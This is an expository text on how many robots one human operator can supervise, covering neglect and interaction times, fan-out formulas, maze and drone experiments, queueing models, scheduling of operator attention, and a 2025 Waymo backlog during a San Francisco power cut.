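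An error of 0.2 is large on a scale where most robots peak at around 0.6. In the simpler mazes, the point-to-point robot's performance fell by roughly 0.015 a second, so an error of 0.2 in the curve would put the neglect time off by about 13 seconds. The small study might be good enough for choosing between two designs, but not for deciding when a supervisor has to return. The test also slightly favored the small samples, because both came from the same sessions as the curves Crandall compared them with.

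### What a measurement has to state

Steinfeld and colleagues observe that researchers in a young technical field often use measures so specific to one application that nobody can compare the results. Neglect times are especially hard to compare, because a figure such as "40 seconds" alone omits nearly all the conditions that produced it.

A report should first describe the task and how the experimenters scored it. Scoring a robot by its progress towards a known goal would produce a different curve from scoring the same robot by the number of survivors it finds. The report should also describe any secondary task, because Crandall and colleagues did not investigate whether a different one would change the interaction time.

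The complexity of the surroundings needs a scale that other people can apply, but the scale changes even within the 2005 paper. The 40-person study uses a score from 0 to 1 calculated from the robot's sensors, while the study in the condemned building numbers its two layouts 1 and 2. A later experiment with teams of three robots grades its mazes by their number of dead ends. Readers can't tell whether the building's complexity 2 was harder than a score of 0.5 in simulation.

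Measured interaction times depend on the operators' skill, and activity times also depend on their trust and effort. Crandall and colleagues advise experimenters to test people with the same skills as those who will use the system. By that standard, the results from 40 novices apply to other novices.

The threshold has to be explicit, including what it is a percentage of. In some comparisons, Crandall set it at half of each robot's peak performance at each level of complexity. The point-to-point robot peaked at 0.6 in simple mazes and 0.42 in harder ones, so its thresholds were 0.3 and 0.21. A relative threshold makes a robot look more tolerant in difficult surroundings than a fixed threshold would. Crandall and colleagues also suggest that a threshold could be based on confidence instead of average performance, such as being 90% sure that the robot won't fail. This would change the robot's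 neglect time, probably making it much shorter.

Finally, a reader needs the number of trials to judge how precise the figure is. Suppose 16 of 20 robots are still moving after 30 seconds. The observed share is 80%, but with so few runs the true share could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If 160 of 200 are still moving, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. Both ranges assume independent runs, so 200 runs by four operators would give a less precise estimate than 200 runs by 40 operators.

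With these details, another laboratory could check the main result for the scripted robot. In simulated mazes with a complexity of 0.35 on Crandall's scale, with student novices giving the instructions, the robot's expected progress towards its goal fell to 0.4 of the maximum after about 30 seconds of neglect. This estimate is based on 57 ten-minute sessions.

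## How many robots can one person look after?

A robot that runs by itself for a minute after 15 seconds of instruction leaves its user free most of the time. The user could spend that time on more robots, and neglect time and interaction time give an estimate of how many.

Olsen and Goodrich begin with robot attention demand (RAD), the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT).

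If NT is 60 seconds and IT is 15 seconds, the user spends 15 seconds out of every 75 on the robot, so RAD is 0.2. The user's free time is the rest, 1 − RAD, or 0.8. Fan-out (FO) is the estimated number of robots one person can operate at once. If each robot takes a fifth of the user's time, the user can operate five:

FO = 1 / RAD = (IT + NT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT = 5.

The user would instruct robots A, B, C, D and E in turn, for 15 seconds each. When the user finishes with robot E, robot A has been alone for 60 seconds and needs help again. A sixth robot would lengthen the round to 90 seconds, so every robot would be alone for 75 seconds and spend the last 15 below the performance threshold. These figures count the time the user needs to catch up with a robot only in IT. Counting it in NT as well would make the fan-out too high.

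Fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. Either doubling the robot's NT to two minutes or halving its IT to 7.5 seconds raises its fan-out from 5 to 9. An operator can also reduce the interaction time per robot by instructing several at once, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) suggests for swarms. If one 15-second command sets five robots going, the user in the example can look after five groups, or 25 robots. But a robot that gets stuck on its own needs separate attention, so group commands help only while the whole group needs the same instruction.

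Real tasks can give much smaller numbers. In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) put the fan-out at 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These figures correspond to attention demands of about 43% and 60%. Rounded down to whole robots, planning raises the limit from one to two.

The same arithmetic can give a minimum number of robots. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) uses it to work out how many robot arms will keep one person busy. The arms carry out parts of a task by themselves, then queue for the person to demonstrate other parts, which provides training data. If an arm works alone for 60 seconds before it needs the person, and each demonstration takes 15 seconds, the person needs at least five arms. A person who rests for a quarter of the time needs only four. A few idle arms are acceptable because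 the aim is to make full use of the person.

Crandall and colleagues treat fan-out as an upper bound on how many robots a supervisor can manage while keeping each one's performance above a threshold. The bound applies to identical robots that work independently, meaning no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. It doesn't account for the time robots lose when several need help at once.

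### What the two formulas count

Olsen and Wood use a different formula, FO = AT / IT, where AT is activity time. The two formulas are easy to reconcile using their relation AT = O × IT + NT, in which O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is active. Substituting it gives

FO = O + NT / IT.

If the robot keeps working throughout the interaction, O is 1 and the fan-out is 1 + NT / IT. If the robot stands still while the user instructs it, O is 0 and the fan-out is one lower. In the example, activity time is 75 seconds in the first case, which gives a fan-out of 5, and 60 seconds in the second, which gives a fan-out of 4.

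The user's workload is the same in both cases. With O at 0, the user still looks after five robots, but one of them is always standing still for instruction, so only four are working. More generally, each robot is active for AT seconds out of every IT + NT. Multiplying that share by the number of robots in the round gives

(IT + NT) / IT × AT / (IT + NT) = AT / IT.

So a fully occupied user can look after 1 + NT / IT robots, and on average AT / IT of them are working at any moment.

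The difference hardly matters for a factory robot that runs for 60 days after a day of setup. One engineer could look after 61 such robots, with 60 running. It matters more for robots that need a minute of instruction for every minute of work. If they stand still during instruction, one user can look after two, but only one works at a time. For a car, O is close to 1 and NT close to 0, so both formulas give a fan-out of about 1. Olsen and Wood conclude that a person can't drive more than one car at once.

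### Teams of different robots

A single fan-out figure doesn't apply to a team whose robots have different neglect and interaction times. Crandall and colleagues instead test whether a particular team is feasible. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the user to interact with all the others:

NT_i ≥ sum of IT_j over all the other robots j.

The team of robots A, B and C passes.

| Robot | NT (seconds) | IT (seconds) | Time needed for the others (seconds) |
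|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 35 |

Now suppose that robot D replaces robot C. Robot D needs less interaction per visit than robot C did, only 5 seconds, but its neglect time is 20 seconds. Robots A and B together take 35 seconds, so the team fails the test.

Crandall and colleagues used a looser test in 2003, which required only that the robots' attention demands add up to no more than 1. The team with robot D passes that test, since 0.20 + 0.33 + 0.20 is 0.73. A user could manage this team by visiting robot D twice in every round, in the order D, A, D, B. Robot D would then be alone for 15 and 20 seconds alternately, which it can tolerate. The 2005 test rules out this schedule because it allows each robot only one visit per round.

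A team can pass the looser 2003 test without having a workable schedule. If robot D's neglect time were only 10 seconds, the three attention demands would still add up to only 0.87, so the team would pass. But one visit to robot A takes 15 seconds, so robot D would fall below its threshold before the user could return, whatever the order of visits. A team that passes the 2005 test does have a workable schedule, at least when calculated from average times.

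### Testing the equation in mazes

Olsen and Wood tested their equation in the maze races described earlier, with simple, bouncing and planning robots. They gave each user more robots than anyone could use and took the average number active as the fan-out. The most direct way to measure fan-out is to add robots until the team stops improving, but this needs many runs at each team size.

They could not time the interactions, because most of the work happens in the user's head, so they rearranged the equation and calculated AT / FO. They called the result interaction effort because they didn't trust their measurements enough to treat it as an exact time. Users controlled all three types of robot the same way, by dragging a marker to where they wanted the robot to go. So if the equation was right, interaction effort should be the same for every type, and smarter robots should have a higher fan-out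 only because they stayed active for longer.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out rose with the robots' intelligence and fell with obstacle density, while effort stayed near 3. Olsen and Wood found no significant difference in effort between robot types at either density, which they take as support for the equation. But each competition involved only eight people, and at 22% density the highest effort was 26% above the lowest, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

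Some of the agreement also comes from how they measured fan-out. Suppose a user gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, and each command keeps a robot active for 15 seconds on average. That makes 3,000 seconds of activity, or an average of five active robots at a time. Dividing the 15 seconds by the five robots gives an interaction effort of 3 seconds, the same as dividing the 600 seconds by the 200 commands. Calculated this way, interaction effort is the average time between commands, whatever the user was doing in between.

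People in the experiment gave commands at about the same rate, roughly one every three seconds, whichever robots they had. This is informative because planning robots might have taken much longer to instruct. But the time between commands equals the interaction time only if users never paused. Frequent pauses would have made the robots look harder to instruct than they were.

In another competition, Olsen and Wood reduced the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so that users had to scroll around the maze. Effort rose by 25% for the bouncing robots, 26% for the planning robots and 46% for the simple robots. These increases support using interaction effort to compare interfaces, since scrolling clearly made the interface worse. However, the equation implies that effort should have stayed equal across the three types.

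Olsen and Wood attribute the exception to how users spent their time. Fan-out for the simple robots fell to 1.12, so users were working with little more than one robot at a time. They spent nearly all their time entering commands and very little planning, and scrolling interferes most with entering commands. With the other robots, fan-out was 2.47 and 3.97, and users spent more of their time planning.

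Olsen and Wood then changed the robots' speed while keeping their intelligence and the interface the same. The last column below is speed multiplied by fan-out, which gives the total distance the active robots travelled per unit of time.

| Robot | Speed | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort | Combined travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 7.21 | 2.54 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 3.51 | 1.21 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
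| Simple | 9 | 3.26 | 0.89 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bouncing | 3 | 13.54 | 4.44 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bouncing | 6 | 9.60 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bouncing | 9 | 5.76 | 1.97 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bouncing | 12 | 4.42 | 1.82 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bouncing | 15 | 4.04 | 1.62 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

Faster robots had shorter activity times and lower fan-outs, as the equation predicts. Effort should have stayed constant, but for the bouncing robots it fell from 3.51 to about 2.5 as fan-out fell. Olsen and Wood suggest that users with fewer active robots spent less time tracking and switching between them. For the fastest simple robots, effort went up, and users couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

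The combined travel also shows why a high fan-out is a poor goal in itself. The fastest bouncing robots had just over a third of the slowest ones' fan-out, but together they covered 82% more distance.

### Predicting how a team will perform

If neglect and interaction times describe a robot well enough, a designer should be able to test people with one or two robots and predict how well they will manage a larger team. Crandall and colleagues tried this with teams of three robots. The robots used either point-to-point control, in which the user gave one instruction per intersection, or region-of-interest control, in which the user placed a marker on the map and the robot found its own way there, exploring if necessary.

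The experimenters first measured the neglect and interaction curves for each type of control by having thirteen people guide robots in six five-minute sessions. They then predicted the performance of all four possible teams of three robots, from all point-to-point to all region-of-interest. For each team, they chose the performance thresholds that gave the highest total performance while keeping the team feasible.

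The robot described earlier, whose performance peaked at 0.8, illustrates the choice. At a threshold of 0.6, it takes 36% of the operator's time, so the operator can manage two robots, each performing at 0.70 on average, for a total of 1.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 lets the operator manage a third robot, and the total rises to 1.8. At 0.2, each robot still takes slightly more than a quarter of the operator's time, so the operator can still manage only three, and the total falls to 1.5.

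Crandall and colleagues converted predicted performance into the time a team would need to reach nine goals. A robot with a top speed of 30 inches a second and a predicted performance of 0.4, for example, would close in on its goals at 12 inches a second. A second group of 24 people then managed the three-robot teams in the same simulated worlds. (Crandall and colleagues gave the number as 23 in their first report of the study.)

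The predicted order of the teams was almost the same as the observed order. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because teams with more region-of-interest robots generally finished sooner, and anyone who knew that region-of-interest control was better could have guessed the order without a model. The predicted times are a better test. They were close to the observed times except in the most complex worlds, where teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted.

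Three goals were open at any time, and any robot could collect any of them, so these users spread the robots out and waited for a goal to appear near one of them instead of guiding each robot in turn. They ignored robots that had no goal in their area. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, which looks back at the experiment, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) compare this to zone defence in sport, where each player covers an area. They argue that users changed how they managed the team because the point-to-point robots' neglect tolerance was too low for users to serve them one after another.

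The model could not predict this strategy because it treats the robots as independent, an assumption that fit the first part of the study, where each robot had its own goal. Its predictions were still useful as a warning. For the teams whose times it predicted incorrectly, it had also predicted that two robots would do as well as three, which suggests that it correctly predicted when operators would be overloaded, though not how they would cope.

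### When the task runs out of work for robots

Fan-out can also exceed the number of robots a task can use, a limit called task saturation. Olsen and Goodrich note that a third robot adds nothing when a field contains only two targets, however good its interface, and that robots block each other if they all start in the same corner.

Olsen and Wood ran into both problems. In their first tests, every robot started in the top left corner, and only a few could work along the edge of the explored area. Once the leading robots got clear, users concentrated on them and left the others behind. Spreading the robots around the outside of the maze solved this, although a real search team would rarely start that way. Showing users the whole maze also made saturation come much earlier, because they only had to send robots to targets already in view. For the races, Olsen and Wood therefore hid every area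 that no robot had visited.

Even then, the number of active robots rose slowly at the start and fell as users found the targets. The average fan-out for a run includes these quiet periods, so it probably understates how many robots a user could handle when there was plenty to do.

Adding people can also saturate a task. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared people working alone with people working in pairs. In one condition, six simulated robots searched five buildings for 12 bombs. A person working alone kept 3.47 robots in use on average, compared with 2.19 per person in the pairs. After 20 minutes, people working alone had found an average of five bombs, and pairs had found about seven between them.

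Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out doesn't always mean lower performance, but their experiment supports this only weakly. Two people sharing six robots could use at most three each, so the set-up limited their fan-out. Pairs also found fewer bombs per person than people working alone, 3.56 against 5. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with eight individuals and a similar number of pairs, the test could easily have missed a real decline. In a second condition with eight additional mine-clearing robots, a pair found about 30 mines, hardly more than the 28 that one person found alone. Most of the mines lay around the entrances to buildings, and the rest were harder to find.

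The second person did make the work easier. In the condition with mines, people in pairs answered 42% more questions on a side task and reported less mental effort. Whetten and colleagues used a simulation to test whether such spare capacity could improve results. Their simulated operator could manage at most ten robots, but total performance was highest when the operator used only half of that capacity and spent the spare time on extra visits. The settings favoured this result, because a robot reached only a tenth of its maximum performance after a visit of normal length, so extra attention could improve it greatly. Spare time would help much less with robots that reach their peak on every visit.

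### Why interaction time may grow with the team

The fan-out formula uses a fixed interaction time, but Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction to take longer as a team grows. They divide interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the instruction. Planning depends very little on the number of robots. Choosing a robot takes longer when there are more to compare, and understanding its situation is harder when the user has just dealt with several others. Olsen and Goodrich think this catching up is probably the biggest limit on fan-out. A mixed team makes it harder because the user also has to recall what each kind of robot can do.

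Even a small increase in visit time has a large effect. Suppose every robot added to the example team makes each visit two seconds longer. With three robots, a visit takes 19 seconds, and each robot is alone for 38. With four, a visit takes 21 seconds, and each robot is alone for 63, three seconds too long. The user can therefore manage three robots rather than five.

Software could choose the next robot for the user, but Olsen and Goodrich see problems with that too. If it shows each robot in turn for a fixed time, the robot that most needs help may have to wait. If it picks the robot making the least progress, it may keep returning the user to a robot they should abandon, such as one with a broken wheel. A user who doesn't know why the software chose a robot may also take longer to understand what is wrong.

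The best direct evidence here comes from *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), in which 12 people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to remove objects from a maze in eight minutes. Any robot still inside at the end was lost. Interaction times were slightly shorter in larger teams, by about two seconds between two robots and eight. But this measure excludes the time spent choosing a robot, which is one of the parts of interaction time that Olsen and Goodrich expected to grow. Crandall and Cummings also estimated that users with more robots were less likely to choose the right one to help. Some of the difficulty of managing a larger team may therefore have led to poor choices rather than longer interactions.

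Neglect times changed much more, rising sharply with team size. Users with two robots often interrupted them to adjust their routes, while users with eight usually let them reach their goals. Robots in larger teams also made longer trips, because users sent them deeper into the maze.

This makes it hard to predict fan-out from a small trial. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots, and teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller teams, so Crandall and Cummings put the actual fan-out between four and six. The formula 1 + NT / IT gave estimates in that range only with measurements from teams of six or eight. Measurements from smaller teams gave lower estimates because users had cut the neglect times short. Olsen and Wood's method also gave a reasonable estimate, about four, only with measurements from the eight-robot teams. Adding the time robots spent waiting made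 the estimates more consistent, but too low. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found instead that both common formulas overestimate fan-out, because they leave out how well people judge what their robots can do.

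## What if robots need help at the same time or depend on one another?

In the fan-out example, one user can look after five robots only if the robots take turns needing help. Each has to run for exactly 60 seconds, stop just as the user finishes with the previous robot, and need exactly 15 seconds of help. Real robots stop at irregular times. Two may get stuck within a second of each other, so one stands idle while the user helps the other. A minute later, all five may be running and the user has nothing to do.

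### Five robots with random timing

Queueing theory has a standard model for this situation, the machine repair problem, in which one repairer looks after several machines that break down at random. Here the user is the repairer, and a robot that needs instructions is a broken machine. Suppose NT and IT still average 60 and 15 seconds but now follow exponential distributions. A running robot is then equally likely to stop in the next second whether it has just started or has been going for two minutes. The user helps robots in the order in which they stop, and a robot stands still both while it waits and while it gets help. With r = IT / NT, the probability that n of the N robots are standing still is

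P_n = P_0 × r^n × N! / (N − n)!,

where P_0 is the probability that all of them are running, and takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For five robots, r is 0.25 and P_0 is 0.2, so the user has nothing to do 20% of the time. On average, 3.2 robots are working, 0.8 are getting help and 1.0 is waiting. In the orderly version, four are working, one is getting help and none is waiting. Irregular timing reduces the team's output by a fifth, even though neither the robots nor the user is slower. When a robot stops, there is a 69% chance that the user is already helping another.

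| Robots | Working | Getting help | Waiting | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 12 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 19 |
| 6 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 1.59 | 27 |
| 8 | 3.88 | 0.97 | 3.15 | 49 |

With five robots, a robot waits longer for help, on average, than the help takes. Robots with more regular times would wait less, though still longer than those in the orderly team.

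### Problems that nobody notices

The repair model assumes that the user sees at once that a robot has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, allow for users who don't, and distinguish three reasons why a robot waits. It may wait during an interaction, while the user works out what is wrong and what to do about it. It may wait in a queue while the user finishes with another robot. It may also wait because the user has lost situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, and doesn't know that the robot needs anything. Both overload and boredom can cause this loss of awareness.

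Waits during the interaction are already part of IT, so Cummings and Mitchell add only the other two to the fan-out formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1, with WT = WT_Q + WT_SA.

WT_Q is the time a robot waits in the queue, and WT_SA is the time lost because nobody has noticed that it needs help. If each robot in the example waited 5 seconds in the queue and went unnoticed for another 10, the estimate would fall from 5 to 3.

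To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, and participants changed the drones' routes when threats or targets changed. Each person used one of four versions of the software. In most versions, participants also gave the orders to arm and fire. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed one session with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

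Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for the queue. Some participants left a drone circling because they forgot to arm and fire, and some let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Capacity fell by 36% with the most automated version, so people missed problems even when the software did the arming and firing.

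The software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes did worst. Its users became so absorbed in removing future conflicts that they lost track of the current situation. This also lengthened the queue, and late in the busier session they faced several difficult replans at once.

Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is uncertain. The finding that unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting is better supported, with shares of 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. These figures may still be too high, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed attention and the participant was not engaged in any task. A participant who had seen the problem and was thinking about it before touching the controls would have counted as unaware.

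### Why the corrected estimate can be too low

The new formula adds waiting time to interaction time, as if waiting used up the operator's attention. But several robots can wait at once. While the operator spends 15 seconds on robot A, robots B, C and D can each lose 15 seconds waiting, which adds up to 45 seconds.

In the repair model, the formula gives different fan-outs for the same robots and user, depending on which team size the wait comes from. The fan-out is 4.3 with the wait from the two-robot team, 2.8 with the 19-second wait from the five-robot team, and 1.9 with the wait from the eight-robot team. The user with five robots keeps 3.2 of them working, not 2.8.

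*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports the waits from an experiment on collecting objects from a maze. The table compares these with the waits the repair model would predict from the same neglect and interaction times.

| Robots | IT (seconds) | NT (seconds) | Measured wait (seconds) | Wait in the repair model (seconds) | Fan-out with measured waits |
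|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 22.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 38.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 1.6 |

All four corrected estimates are below two, but the actual fan-out was four to six. Cummings and Mitchell had offered their formula as an upper limit, which the actual fan-out exceeded in this experiment.

The repair model accounts for between 84% and 94% of the measured waits. If that is right, robots in the maze mostly waited because the user was busy, while the drones mostly waited because nobody had noticed them. One likely reason for the difference is that the maze display, as Crandall and Cummings describe it, showed a warning beside a robot's button when the robot reached its goal or found an object. The model's match with the measured waits could be partly luck, because users often redirected a robot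 before it stopped, and Crandall and Cummings counted that as no wait.

Few other experiments could settle the matter. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviews 35 non-military studies of one person working with several robots, and lists only three that used waiting times to measure the operator's attention. The review also found that few researchers had looked for the point at which adding another robot stops helping.

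### When a team can be larger than its fan-out

In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) concluded that fan-out is a lower limit on the maximum team size, although other researchers use it as an upper limit. Mau analysed the factors that affect team size mathematically and checked the analysis in simulation. When task lengths varied or the robots differed, the largest team a person could manage always equalled or exceeded the fan-out.

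The repair model suggests how both views can be right. With five robots, the user is free for a fifth of the time. A sixth robot takes up some of that time and raises the average number working from 3.20 to 3.53, even though every robot now waits longer. Each further robot adds less, and the average can never exceed four, because the user can restart only one robot every 15 seconds and each then runs for 60 seconds. A team of five robots with perfectly regular times would reach that limit. Irregular timing therefore lowers the output of a given team but also raises the number of robots needed to keep one person fully occupied.

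Which limit applies depends on whether a robot can wait for help. A robot surveying a field loses only surveying time if it stands still for 49 seconds, but a drone heading for a missile battery may need help sooner than that. Crandall and colleagues required every robot to stay above its performance threshold, and under that rule irregular timing can only make the team smaller.

Mau's earlier paper with John Dolan, *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, also leaves out the kind of waiting that dominated the drone experiment, which happens when an operator overlooks a robot that needs help. In the paper's model, each robot has an exact figure or accurate estimate of how long its problem will take to fix, and the operator follows an ordered list of requests. The results apply best to robots that can stop safely, report that they have stopped and wait.

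Filling all of a person's free time can also hurt their performance. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, the user is busy 69% of the time with four robots and 80% with five.

### Choosing which robot to help first

When several robots are waiting, the order in which the operator helps them affects their total downtime. Mau and Dolan wanted to reduce this downtime because human labor is expensive. They put the cost of the staff who monitored the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity at roughly $100,000 a day.

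Suppose two robots stop at the same time, and one needs 10 minutes of help and the other 5. The operator works for 15 minutes in either order, but the order changes the robots' total downtime. If the operator starts with the longer job, one robot is out of action for 10 minutes and the other for 15, a total of 25. If the operator starts with the shorter job, the robots are out of action for 5 and 15 minutes, a total of 20.

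It is harder to decide whether to interrupt a job already under way. Suppose robot A needs 10 minutes, and two minutes into the job robot B stops with a 7-minute problem. Mau and Dolan assume that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning, as it might if a robot were picking up a soil sample. Switching to robot B gets it going 8 minutes sooner but delays robot A by 9, so the operator should carry on. In general, switching pays only if

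a_A > a_B + 2Δt,

where a_A and a_B are the full lengths of the two jobs and Δt is the time already spent on robot A. That time counts twice because switching throws away the work done on robot A and because robot B would have had less time left to wait anyway. In simulation, a scheduling method based on this rule gave less downtime than existing methods such as first come, first served.

The calculation treats all robots as equally important, but a rescuer might not. It also relies on the robots' estimates. A robot that reports a two-minute problem when it has a ten-minute one will go to the front of the queue and delay the robots behind it.

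In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) compared three queues for human operators searching for victims: one that let operators choose for themselves (the open queue), one that was first come, first served, and one that put the shortest job first. The shortest-first queue was statistically indistinguishable from the best queue on every measure except missed victims, where first come, first served did best and the open queue did worst. Each of the other two queues came last on at least one measure. A queue chosen for speed may therefore be slightly worse for finding people, which is a serious drawback in a rescue.

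When the supervisor has to walk to the robots, the order also matters because each rescue changes how far away the others are. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) considers small farm robots that drive between rows of crops and get stuck on fallen plants, which a remote operator can't move out of the way.

Say robot A is stuck 30 seconds' walk to the east, and robots B and C are stuck side by side 40 seconds to the west. A supervisor who goes to the nearest robot first reaches robot A after 30 seconds and the other two after 100, for a total wait of 230 seconds even if the repairs take no time. Going west first gives waits of 40, 40 and 110, a total of 190 seconds.

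Ji and colleagues' software plans the supervisor's whole route instead of one rescue at a time. It gives each stuck robot a value, the extra distance the robot is expected to travel if freed, and subtracts a penalty for the supervisor's walking. The best route can leave out a robot that is too far away to be worth the trip. Because the robots keep moving, the software recalculates the route as the situation changes. On a simulated farm, the job took less time and the supervisor spent less time working than with simpler methods.

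### Robots that don't always ask

A team can also shorten the queue by sending fewer requests. In 1969 Naor published a model in which customers look at the length of a queue and decide whether to join it. If service is worth R to a customer, waiting costs C per second and each service takes 1/μ seconds on average, the customer joins when n people are already there only if

R − nC/μ ≥ 0.

If each visit takes 15 seconds and gains a robot 60 seconds of work, the limit is four robots ahead of it in the queue. With more than four, the robot loses more time waiting than it gains from the visit.

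Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, point out that the model ignores what may happen to a robot that goes without help. They simulated five boats monitoring water quality. A boat that carried on without help had a 90% chance of failing if its battery was low, 40% if it was crossing a dangerous area, and 20% if it was about to lose its radio connection. A failed boat then took more of the operator's time than an early request would have.

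The boats learned by trial and error when to request help and when to carry on. Boats that had access to the queue length lost up to 68% less time than boats that always requested help and waited their turn. Much of the gain came from this information, since boats without it waited considerably longer. A single learning program that tracked the state of every boat did slightly worse than the boats did learning separately, because it had far more situations to learn about.

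The size of the saving depends partly on the simulation's settings. Requests arrived about 93% as fast as the simulated operator could handle them, and at that load even a few fewer requests shorten the queue a lot. The settings also made lost time the only penalty for failure, as Raeissi and Farinelli acknowledge. If a failed boat could sink or hit a swimmer, a 20% chance of failure would be much too high, however long the queue.

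Planning before the robots set out can prevent some clashes, but only between requests for help that someone can foresee. *Scheduling and path-planning for operator oversight of multiple robots* (2021) presents a method, tested in simulation and on real hardware, for designing robots' routes and behaviour so that a few operators can oversee many robots. For example, if two robots would each need a person's help at a doorway at the same time, one could take a slightly longer route and arrive 20 seconds later.

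### Sharing robots between operators

When two people each look after five robots, one may have three robots waiting while the other has nothing to do. If they share all ten, whoever is free can take the next request. In the repair model, sharing cuts the average wait from 19 seconds to 13 and raises the number of working robots from 6.4 to 6.8.

Sharing may lengthen visits, because an operator needs longer to catch up on a robot they last saw ten minutes ago or have never seen. If the average visit grows from 15 seconds to 17, the number of working robots falls to 6.3, which erases the gain, and the operators would do better to keep their own five robots.

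Operators can keep some of that familiarity by dividing the work by type. In the bomb and mine search that Whetten and colleagues ran, nobody assigned roles, but in many pairs one person concentrated on the mine-clearing robots and the other on the robots that searched buildings. Pairs found more mines when the two people differed more in how many mine-clearing robots they used, with a correlation of 0.89. The number of bombs found showed no such relationship.

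Whetten and colleagues conclude that specialisation is a key to good performance with mixed teams. But their measure doesn't separate specialisation from how much a pair used the mine-clearing robots. A pair in which one person ran six of these robots and the other none would score 6, while a pair that hardly used them would score close to 0 however it divided the work. The high scorers may have found more mines because they had more robots looking for them.

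Working together also takes time. Whetten and colleagues simulated two operators with five robots each who lost 20% of their performance to communication. The pair still did better than one fully occupied operator with ten robots. Extra visits greatly improved the robots' performance in this simulation, so it shows the benefit of a second operator under favourable conditions.

### When one event stops many robots

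The calculations so far assume that robots stop independently. Under that assumption, all five robots in the example are stopped at once only about 2% of the time. But a failed radio mast, a sudden storm or a faulty software update could stop all of them at once. The last robot would then wait a minute while the operator helped the other four. Sharing ten robots between two operators would not prevent this delay, because each operator would still have five requests.

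Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. According to the company, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. So many cars asked for confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up, and some added to the traffic jams while they waited.

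Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This reduces the number of requests, which helps more than a better queue when nearly every car needs help with the same problem.

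Average times don't show how long cars could wait when many need help at once. Take a hypothetical fleet of 600 cars, each of which asks for help once an hour and needs 15 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 241, so by that measure three people could cover the fleet, and a company that employs ten seems to have plenty to spare. But if a power cut makes all 600 cars ask within five minutes, they need 150 minutes of work. Ten people take 15 minutes to finish it, and the last cars to ask wait about ten minutes. If this happens once a year, it barely changes the average neglect time.

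A fleet operator therefore needs to know how many cars a single event could stop, as well as how often one car stops. Where the cars wait for help also matters, because a hundred cars stopped at the kerb inconvenience their passengers, but in the middle of junctions they can also block ambulances.

### Robots that share a task

The task itself can also make robots depend on one another. For example, two robots might push a long box down a corridor, one at each end. If one gets ahead, the box turns and the user has to correct both, so neglect time depends on the pair. If each robot runs for an exponentially distributed time that averages 60 seconds, one of them will need attention after 30 seconds on average.

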